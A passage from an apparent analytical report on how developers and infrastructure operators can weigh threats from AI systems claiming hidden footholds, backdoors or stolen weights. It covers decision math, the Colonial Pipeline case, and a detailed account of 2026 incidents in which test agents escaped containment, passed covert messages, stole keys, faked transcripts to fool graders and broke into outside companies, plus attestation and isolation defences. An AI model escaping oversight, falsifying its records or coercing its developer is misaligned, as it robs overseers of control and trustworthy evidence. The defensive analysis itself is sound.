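Demonstrations on models can mislead in the same way. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that even models without a backdoor make mistakes when somebody changes an input slightly. One strange prompt that makes a successor misbehave is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A better test would be for the developer to choose many inputs at random, name the outputs it wants, and ask the AI to produce them by making tiny changes to the inputs.

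How much such a test reveals depends on the type of backdoor. With the random-feature construction, anyone who sees a single altered input can trigger the backdoor on any other input. With the signature construction, observers learn nothing that helps them alter a new input, so the AI could prove its claim repeatedly and keep the secret. Even then, the developer would learn from the demonstration which model to replace. If the developer had a clean older model and could switch to it before the AI used the backdoor, the AI could raise the developer's estimate of *p* to nearly 100 per cent and still get nothing.

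## Claims to hold access to infrastructure

The operator of a power station or water system often can't replace equipment that an AI claims to have access to, and can't leave it switched off for long, whereas a developer can retire a suspect model and go back to an older one. Such a claim is also fairly plausible, since AI agents broke into several organizations' systems in 2026. But being able to log in to a company's computers is very different from being able to wreck its machinery, and a frightened operator may not distinguish between them.

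### Why operators struggle to rule out a foothold

Infrastructure companies usually have an office network, which handles email and billing, and a control network, which runs the pumps, valves and switches. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, and much of it keeps few logs. An engineer may see what a controller is doing now but not who connected to it a few months ago. Security staff also hesitate to scan old devices, because scanning can make the devices fail.

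A plant's office and control networks are seldom completely separate. Companies link them so that managers can get production figures and engineers can check on the plant from their desks. Each link gives an intruder on the office network a possible route to the controls, so a company that finds an intruder there can't assume that the control network is clean.

Suppliers often connect remotely to maintain the equipment they sold. If an intruder used a supplier's account, the operator's records might show only what looked like routine maintenance. The supplier's own logs might show the intrusion, but the operator can't search those without the supplier's help.

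### Why Colonial halted its pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its office systems and copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data. A month later its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He believed the attackers had come in through an old remote-access account that the company hadn't meant to keep in use. The test break-ins Colonial had paid for had not revealed the account.

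A control-room supervisor shut down the Colonial Pipeline on the morning of the May 2021 ransomware attack, largely because the company couldn't rule out that the attackers, DarkSide, had reached the pipeline's controls. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, described a ransom note about encrypted and stolen data and mentioned no claim to control the pipeline. He said the company probably didn't know for days whether the attackers had reached the controls. Staff drove 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile pipeline in case somebody had also attacked it physically. By the time of the congressional hearing, the security firm Mandiant had not confirmed any evidence that DarkSide had reached the control network.

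Blount told the senators that even a 1 per cent chance of compromised controls justified the halt, and he made the same argument to the House the next day (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A precaution costs less than refusing and carrying on when *K* is less than *eprL*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the halt is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than 100 times its cost, even if the attackers are certain to strike and the halt removes all the danger. Blount also said that DarkSide doesn't typically go after control systems, which suggests a low *r*. If *r* were 0.1, the loss would have to be more than 1,000 times the cost.

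A halt on the first morning is easier to defend than the 1 per cent rule, because a few hours without fuel do little harm and the company could expect to learn more in that time. *K* then grows every day, so an operator in this position should keep asking whether the remaining doubt still justifies the halt.

Doubt about the controls better explains why the halt began than why it lasted until the following Wednesday. Colonial needed some of its encrypted office systems to restart the pipeline safely. It ran small sections by hand, but its operations staff thought repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Senator Rob Portman described Colonial's decision as an attempt to stop the attackers from moving further, and even a company that was sure its controls were clean might have disconnected them for that reason.

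### What the halt cost and what the ransom bought

Colonial paid DarkSide 75 bitcoin, about $4.4 million, on 8 May, and American authorities later recovered 63.7 of them. The payment was a concession, but Colonial halted its pipeline as a precaution, and none of the money lost in the halt went to DarkSide. The pipeline normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so the five-day halt held up roughly 500 million gallons, and the ransom came to less than a cent per gallon. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. The halt almost certainly cost the public far more than Colonial paid in ransom.

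The halt also gave Colonial more reason to pay the ransom, because Blount wanted every tool that might get the fuel moving sooner. Colonial had good backups but needed days to work through them. The ransom bought a decryption tool that Blount called helpful but imperfect. According to SC Media's *I did not like handing that money over to criminals*, Mandiant's chief technology officer rejected reports that the tool hadn't worked, though he allowed that it may have had bugs.

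An AI with only an unproven foothold couldn't sell Colonial anything like that tool. It could promise that the controls were clean, but no operator should restart a pipeline based on a promise from the system that threatened it. The operator would still have to search the controls, and perhaps keep the pipeline shut during the search. Doubt about the controls can therefore do an operator a lot of harm without giving it much reason to concede.

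### Years inside American networks

American agencies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. They confirmed that it had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, according to TSA's *US and international partners publish cybersecurity advisory* (2024). The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the main official account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies had seen signs that the group kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years.

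Hernandez explains in *Joint Fact Sheet Warns of Volt Typhoon Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the group avoids malicious software and uses the tools already on a victim's machines. A scan for malicious programs may therefore miss the intrusion. If such a scan has a 30 per cent chance of finding a real foothold, a clean result lowers *p* from 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, whereas the 90 per cent search in the earlier example lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

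CISA advises operators to turn on logging, store the logs centrally, and plan to replace equipment that its makers no longer support. These steps are meant to catch intruders, but they would also make it harder for an AI to bluff about its access, because the operator could check the AI's claims against the logs.

CISA (2025) describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers besides Volt Typhoon who sought long-term access to networks around the world. These cases show that an intruder can stay hidden for years, so an operator can't dismiss a claimed foothold just because nothing has gone wrong. They don't show how common hidden footholds are, since nobody can count the ones investigators missed. An AI agent, which may run for only a few hours, might also lack the staff and patience of a state agency.

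### How late developers learned of their agents' break-ins

In 2026, AI developers often discovered break-ins by their AIs weeks or months after they happened, so an operator can't assume that the developer would already know about one.

OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face a week late, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had broken into real systems, at three organizations in all. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another,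 Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, says that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. OpenAI didn't tell the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff picked up the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI attributed its delay in telling the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way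 too long’ to reveal agents*.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May. It guessed passwords in one run and used login details it had found in public code repositories in the other two, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It isn't clear whether Google or Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, noticed first. Google says it detected the incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Irregular says it told Google and three other developers about such breaches in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

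| Developer | Break-in | Developer knew | Victims told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| OpenAI (Medicare portal) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Google | May | July | By 18 September |

These delays mean that a lack of alarms is weak evidence against a claimed foothold. Suppose a developer starts with a *p* of 5 per cent and believes its monitoring would catch four in five intrusions within two months. Two months without an alarm would lower *p* to about 1 per cent. If the monitoring would catch only one in ten, *p* should fall only to about 4.5 per cent.

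These incidents are a much weaker reason to raise *p* above its starting value. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Anthropic reports no threat in any of the six, so the figure is little evidence of how often a threat is true. The published accounts describe access to websites, databases and credentials, not industrial controls. OpenAI also found no evidence that its agent kept its access to the Medicare portal after breaking in.

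Anthropic's review also gives developers some reason for confidence, because it began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. A developer that keeps full records of what its agents did could run a similar search as soon as one of them claimed a foothold, and finding nothing might lower *p* a lot. The search would be less reliable against an AI that was hiding its actions. In these incidents, Claude mostly believed it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning showed what it was doing.

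The operator can't run that search, so it would have to rely on the developer to report the result quickly. OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time and told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Australia plans to make such reports compulsory, though the announcement set no deadlines. A report that took 48 hours would come too late if the AI had given the operator only a day.

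### From access to physical damage

An intruder who wanted to damage a chemical plant would need to know which valves matter, how much pressure the vessels can stand and how the staff would react. The plant also has protection that doesn't depend on its main control system. Relief valves open by themselves when the pressure gets too high, and many plants have separate safety controllers that stop the process when readings become dangerous.

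Past attacks suggest that these obstacles matter. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, but the controllers shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The Stuxnet program did destroy uranium centrifuges in Iran, but its makers knew the equipment in detail.

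An AI could tell the truth about its access and still be capable of only limited harm. Suppose it threatens to destroy an electricity company's equipment, and the company puts the chance that the AI has a foothold in its office network at 5 per cent. If the foothold exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI can reach the controls, and if it can, a 10 per cent chance that it can cause lasting damage. The table uses the earlier values of *r* and *s*, 0.6 and 0.2, and counts each loss in addition to those above it.

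| What the AI can do | Probability | Added loss | Worth conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the office network | 5% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Also cause a temporary blackout | 1% | $500 million | $2 million |
| Also do lasting damage | 0.1% | $10 billion | $4 million |

The refusal limit is $7 million. If the company treated any foothold as the power to do $10 billion of damage, it would set the limit above $200 million. Proof of access to the office network would raise the limit only to $140 million, because the company would still doubt that the AI could go further. The AI would therefore do better making an unproven claim to a company that equates access with that power than proving its access to a company that considers how far the AI could get.

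A temporary outage can still be very serious. Colonial's was, even though its pipeline suffered no known physical damage, and patients may die if a hospital loses power. A capable AI may also get from access to damage more easily than a human intruder, since it could work through manuals and engineering drawings much faster. An operator should ask its engineers what somebody with control of its computers could make the equipment do, preferably before it receives a threat.

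### Concede, disconnect or ignore

An operator's usual precaution is to disconnect the control network from the office network and the outside world. Ignoring a claim of access here means refusing the demand and operating as normal, though the operator should still search its systems for signs of that access.

As before, conceding makes sense only when *C* is below both the refusal limit and the precaution limit. Otherwise the operator should disconnect if *K* is below *eprL* and ignore the claim if it isn't. The next table gives three illustrative cases in which meeting the demand costs $10 million and disconnecting removes nine-tenths of the expected loss.

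| Claimed foothold | *p* | *L* | *K* | Ignore | Disconnect | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utility's billing system | 5% | $50 million | $5 million | **$1.5 million** | $5.15 million | $10.5 million |
| A water system that staff can run by hand | 1% | $1 billion | $2 million | $6 million | **$2.6 million** | $12 million |
| A pipeline that staff can't run by hand | 1% | $10 billion | $300 million | $60 million | $306 million | **$30 million** |

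The pipeline company should concede because it has a lot to lose and no cheap way to protect itself. If it could run its pipeline in isolation for less than $24 million, disconnecting would be better than conceding. Blount told the senators that Colonial would look at running its whole system by hand in future, but that many of the people who used to do this were retiring or had already left.

Conceding also makes sense for the pipeline company only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than ten percentage points. That is more plausible for a short delay than for a permanent concession, because the company can use the time to look for the foothold and close it.

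The figures in the table are based on the operator paying for the concession. If the AI wants its developer to cancel a shutdown, the burden falls on the developer, and the concession may cost the operator nothing. Even the water company would then prefer a concession, with an expected loss of $2 million, to disconnecting for $2.6 million. The threatened operators might therefore press the developer to give in.

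## What investigators could establish after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents are not known to have made any threat or demand, but the breach is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside researchers published a 91-page analysis on the same day, according to Fortune. Readers can use these documents to work out roughly what a well-equipped developer knew at each stage, and so how it could have responded to an agent that did make a threat.

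### From the first signs to the culprit

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and, in these tests, without internet access. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and they began using it to leave each other messages. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first file agents wrote there to 20 April.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
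| 12 May | Left their first message for other agents | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Found the intrusion, revoked credentials and rebuilt the server |
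| 7 July | Began new runs | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Lost access as the tests ended | Connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The alert on 19 July came about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw signs of trouble, and 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet.

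Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach, and had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

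If an agent had told OpenAI on 18 July that it had helped break into Hugging Face, OpenAI might reasonably have taken the claim for a bluff. The claim could have been true, but OpenAI had not yet connected its own records with the breach, and anyone who had read the news could have said the same thing. Calling Hugging Face would have been the quickest way to find out, because the evidence that settled the matter was split between the two companies.

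### A clean-up that seemed to work

The first clean-up looked successful for almost two weeks. OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed around midday, but another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another that nobody knew about. OpenAI had also treated the problem mainly as an attack on one server. The rebuild erased the agents' message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people leading the response didn't know the board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in late May and on-call staff had seen it on 27 June.

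A new server also did not change what the models had learned. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI later found that this kind of unauthorized probing had become more common during one of that model's training runs. The test also still contained the tasks that had led agents to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

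The payments company's $50 million rebuild left the AI with no leverage only because it removed nine-tenths of the expected loss from refusing. If the rebuild removed only a fifth, its total expected cost would be $290 million, and the AI's leverage would be $190 million. A company that made the same mistake as OpenAI would refuse the demand, rebuild, and think it was much safer than it was.

### What the second clean-up took

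On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six sets of containers that agents had started. They also disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the package server) that agents had used for messages. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Later they removed the package server from that research environment.

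By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models responsible for the breach and locking down the weights. On 29 July they discovered another *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model, from the same family. It had been handling little traffic, and they shut it down that day.

If an agent had claimed on 24 July that a related model was still available on OpenAI's machines, it would have been right, though OpenAI believed the opposite at the time. This was the easiest kind of search for a hidden copy, because OpenAI owned the hardware, had the authority to look anywhere, and was searching for something that nobody is known to have hidden.

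### Keys that outlast the intruder

People who clean up after an intrusion often look for an *implant*, a malicious program left behind to let the intruder back in. In this case, some of the agents regained administrator access without one.

The package server used a secret signing key to issue digital passes, which it accepted as proof of identity. Anyone with a copy of the key could make valid passes too. Agents stole the key on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found key material that the earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves an administrator pass.

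Investigators can search for an implant, and removing it ends the access it provided. A stolen key is harder to find because it can sit in an ordinary file or on somebody else's computer. Deleting the 22 administrator accounts would have achieved little if the old key had still worked, because whoever held it could have given themselves access again. The agents that used the leftover material weren't the ones that stole it, so a developer can't assume that shutting down the original intruders removes the danger.

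A defender can make every copy of a stolen key useless by changing the key, which can't be done with stolen model weights. The difficulty is knowing which keys to change. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets in the cloud storage where OpenAI keeps credentials, including some that belonged to its intrusion detection tool. If each secret took an hour to change, changing all of them would take one engineer about 24 working weeks, or a team of 20 a little over a week.

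Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. The same precaution is a sensible response to any AI that says it still has a password.

### What "no evidence" was worth

Agents also replaced a trusted software image (a packaged program with the files it needs to run) on OpenAI's package server with one of their own. OpenAI confirmed this but "found no evidence" that any other workload had downloaded or run the agents' image.

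Finding no record that the image was run is more reassuring if a run would probably have left a trace. Suppose OpenAI had initially put the chance of a run at 20 per cent. Finding nothing would lower that to about 1.2 per cent if a run had a 95 per cent chance of appearing in its records, but only to about 11 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance. OpenAI doesn't say how complete the relevant records were, so an outsider can't tell which figure is more accurate.

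Traces can also disappear without anyone trying to hide them. On 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests, someone deleted containers and storage that the agents had created. OpenAI's timeline doesn't identify who did it, but the timing suggests the agents were tidying up.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the day the company announced the breach, reports "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets on its site, but describes the company's own software packages and images as "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it implies that staff checked the software and it passed, though Hugging Face doesn't explain how they checked it. One possible reason for the difference is that a company can compare its own packages with the source it built them from, whereas strangers upload the models on its site and may change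 them at any time.

Even the stronger claim covers only what it mentions. OpenAI reported in August that agents had altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to its code, which never reached a release. The published software could therefore be clean even though the agents could write to where Hugging Face keeps its source code. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such findings "bounded" and points out that seeing no bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't mean that no data left Hugging Face's systems.

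The weaker claim should also be given with its date. OpenAI's report describes agents putting private data into public datasets on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face may not have meant this by tampering, since an intruder can fill its own dataset without touching anyone else's. But the July statement was not a full account of what had happened to public datasets, and Hugging Face had warned that it was still working out whether the breach affected customers' data.

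By late July, Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. That count includes only actions that left enough of a trace to reconstruct. Hugging Face says it also had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

### What the outside investigators checked

The security company CrowdStrike had the broadest task. OpenAI (2026) says CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in its own network and in Hugging Face's, and how this affected other companies. That would cover most of what a defender wants to know after a break-in. However, this description comes from OpenAI, which also lists CrowdStrike among the experts it hired to assist its lawyers.

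METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, jointly ran a narrower investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied how the agents reasoned and cooperated, focusing almost entirely on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, whether its safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was sound, and everything after 13 July, including the takeover of the research cluster.

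METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period covered, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The investigators had more access than outsiders normally get. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. In its general advice on such inquiries, METR had asked that investigators be able to run the model so they can see whether it repeats the behavior in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause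 investigations*.

To estimate how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues also picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, but that they could see only a little over 90 per cent of it because of gaps within transcripts. These estimates help readers judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing, but OpenAI gives no comparable figure for the altered image.

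The surviving records were not entirely reliable either. Agents had learned to make their transcripts show false commands or results, hoping to fool the system that scored the test. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries. The ones found were small, obvious experiments. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster it ran on.

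OpenAI writes in its own report that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of the models' actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The two findings may concern different records, but OpenAI doesn't explain how both can be true. A developer that had received a threat would need to know whether those logs had been altered, because they would be its main evidence about whether the threat was real.

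There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summarized an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's repository without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have. Hugging Face also used an AI in its investigation, but it ran another developer's model on its own machines, after commercial models had refused to process the attack data.

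### Did a copy of the model leave?

The most important question for assessing a later threat is whether the agents copied any model weights out of OpenAI. *but have the weights left the server* called on the public to demand an answer after every such escape, however unlikely a copy seemed, though it did not consider one very likely in this case. It argued that companies in other dangerous industries have to demonstrate that they are safe, so OpenAI should present enough evidence to convince independent experts that no copy was at large.

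OpenAI doesn't say whether the weights stayed inside, either in its technical report and the accompanying article or in its July announcement and the two updates to it. It also doesn't say that it looked for signs of copying and found none.

It says it afterwards moved the models' checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make later copying harder, but they don't show whether anyone made copies before 23 July.

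There are good reasons to think the agents didn't take any model weights. They were trying to pass a test, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. A copy of the weights would not have helped them do that. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The cluster that agents took over supported the virtual machines in which they ran their code, and the weights may have been elsewhere.

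But these are mostly reasons to doubt that the agents would have wanted a copy. Whether they could have made one depends partly on what the 956 secrets gave access to, and OpenAI identifies only a few of them. The joint investigation couldn't settle this because the extent of the compromise was outside its scope.

OpenAI could give a useful answer without proving that the weights weren't copied. It could say whether any account the agents controlled could reach the machines that held the weights, how much data left those machines between April and July, and on which days its records were incomplete. Checks on the models' answers, like those described earlier, would cover one more route. OpenAI says it is now adding controls that detect unusually large transfers, which should make the question easier to answer next time.

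While that question remains open, a person or an AI could falsely claim next year to hold a copy of the research model, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts of the incident would contradict the claim. OpenAI could still test the claim with the random-weights check described earlier. Because OpenAI never released the model, even a message in the model's style would be some evidence of a copy.

### Pauses without a threat

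OpenAI's precautions caused what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research", even though there is no sign that any agent asked for anything. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff ran smaller experiments to check the safeguards.

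The agents gained nothing from any of this, so it was not leverage. But an AI that wanted to delay its successor might notice how much delay this intrusion caused, even though delay was not its purpose.

OpenAI also now uses an automated monitor to read the reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. When the monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, the staff on call should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have been much better than the response on 27 June, when staff let the test continue. However, a false alarm will also stop the work if staff need more than half an hour to disprove it.

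OpenAI says that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor would probably do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

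In September, Senator Josh Hawley added to the pressure for a fuller account by opening an inquiry into the breach and asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley can press for answers that METR and Redwood had agreed not to seek, including how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems and whether any weights left those systems.

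## Attestation and verifiable isolation

A developer that receives a threat has to judge it partly on evidence from machines the AI may have tampered with. Attestation and verifiable isolation can provide evidence that stays reliable even if an intruder controls some of those machines. *Attestation* is a cryptographically signed report of what software a machine has loaded, which an outside party can check. *Verifiable isolation* means that outsiders can confirm, without trusting a system, that it is separated from other networks.

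### How attestation works

A chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and certifies the matching public key. Only the chip can sign data with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

When the machine starts, it takes a *measurement* of each program before running it. The measurement is a *hash*, a short number calculated from the program's code. Altering one character changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash. The machine combines the measurements in order. If *M* is the value so far and *P* is the next program, the new value is

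H(*M* ‖ H(*P*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Later programs can add to this value but can't set it back, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own start.

An outside computer, the *verifier*, then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the final measurement. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the signature must be new. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with an approved value. If both checks pass, the verifier might send the machine the key that decrypts a model's weights.

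Large AI models run mostly on *accelerators*, processors designed for the arithmetic these models use, so a report about the main processor's software covers only part of the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a lab would need from its accelerators to withstand the most capable state hackers. Each accelerator would have its own identity key, record its start-up measurements and run only signed code. It would also decrypt the weights only inside itself and prevent the host computer from accessing the memory that holds them, so an intruder who controlled the host would see only encrypted weights.

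Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to involve chipmakers early, because such features take years to develop. They also urge labs to test a sample of accelerators on delivery.

### What a valid report shows

A valid attestation report shows that a chip with a certified key signed the report's start-up measurements after the verifier asked for them. This assumes the key is still secret and the hardware works as designed.

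An attestation report identifies the software a machine started, but that software may have flaws. An intruder who exploits one after start-up changes nothing the machine measured, so the next report will still be valid. If the approved version contains a backdoor like Thompson's, every machine that runs it will pass attestation.

A valid report also doesn't cover what the machine did before its last restart. The machine could have run other software last week, sent out the weights, and then restarted with the approved version. Attestation can therefore refute an AI's claim to have replaced the start-up software on a company's servers, if every server answers the verifier, but not a claim to have stolen a password or copied the weights.

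Attestation may be more useful for making precautions cheaper. In the earlier example, a $400 million rebuild left the AI with $200 million of leverage over the payments company. Suppose the company could restart its existing machines from clean software and use attestation to confirm that each machine had loaded that software. If this cost $150 million and removed nine-tenths of the expected loss, as the rebuild would, the AI's leverage would fall to $80 million. If there were a one in five chance that the reports were forged and the restart achieved nothing, the leverage would be $134 million.

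### Forged reports and the makers' replies

Attestations can be forged. In 2025 researchers with physical access to machines defeated several of the protected areas that Intel and AMD build into their processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names three such attacks: Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, which relied on the same processors.

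Intel replied that physical attacks of this type remained outside what it designed the technology to resist. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat such enclaves are supposed to guard against. AMD has released fixes for at least one other attack that required physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope too, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

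How much physical tampering matters depends on who is checking. A developer verifying its own machines can lock the room that holds them, and an AI with no human accomplice can't attach anything to a circuit board. But a government verifying the developer's claims can't rely on the lock, because the developer controls access to the room.

A later result is more troubling for the developer. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers presenting at a 2026 security conference forged AMD's attestation reports from the position of a malicious cloud host, without physical access. An AI that had taken over the host might be in a similar position. Before relying on a valid report, a defender should find out whether anyone has forged reports on that type of chip, and whether its own chips have the fix.

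### The parts of verifiable isolation

Isolation limits what can enter or leave a system, and some isolation measures depend on wiring that software can't change. For each measure, the table gives one claim that it could be used to disprove and one that it couldn't.

| Measure | Could refute a claim that | Couldn't refute a claim that |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | The AI can send commands over it from a plant's office to its controls | Someone carried altered software into the plant |
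| Cap on outgoing traffic | A full copy of the weights left last month | A password left last month |
| Protected log | The AI logged in to a particular server on Tuesday | The AI used a machine that keeps no log |
| Inventory of the weights | The AI is running from an old copy on the developer's servers | An unauthorized copy exists elsewhere |
| Outside inspection | The developer never installed the cap | Something happened that the inspectors couldn't see |

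A one-way link can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A power station could use one to send readings to its office without letting commands come back, and a lab could use one to bring in training data without letting weights out. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so it may have to send everything twice. Incoming data can also be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs screen outside data in a separate area, but they acknowledge that the best available screening can't reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker has planted.

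A log is good evidence only if the AI couldn't have changed it. The developer can record traffic on a device that the AI can't log in to, and send each entry to storage that accepts additions but no edits. The developer can also include the hash of each entry in the next one, and give the latest hash to an outsider every day. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to change every later hash to hide the change, and the result wouldn't match the outsider's copy.

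Even a perfectly secure log protects entries only after they are written, so a compromised machine can still send it false ones, much as some of OpenAI's agents made their transcripts show commands they hadn't run. A record from a separate network device is therefore better evidence than one from the suspect machine.

An inventory lists every authorized copy of the weights, including backups and old checkpoints, and who can read each one. In a talk titled *Security*, the head of the task force behind the draft standard says that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Limiting traffic from the data center doesn't secure those copies. OpenAI discovered another checkpoint six days after staff had reported shutting down the whole family of models. An inventory might have revealed it sooner.

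Outside inspectors make the other measures useful to people who don't trust the developer. A hospital under threat can't examine the developer's network, but inspectors could check that a link runs in only one direction, try to send data faster than the cap allows, and keep the daily hashes. They would have to return unannounced, since someone could add a second cable after they left.

### A gigabyte a day

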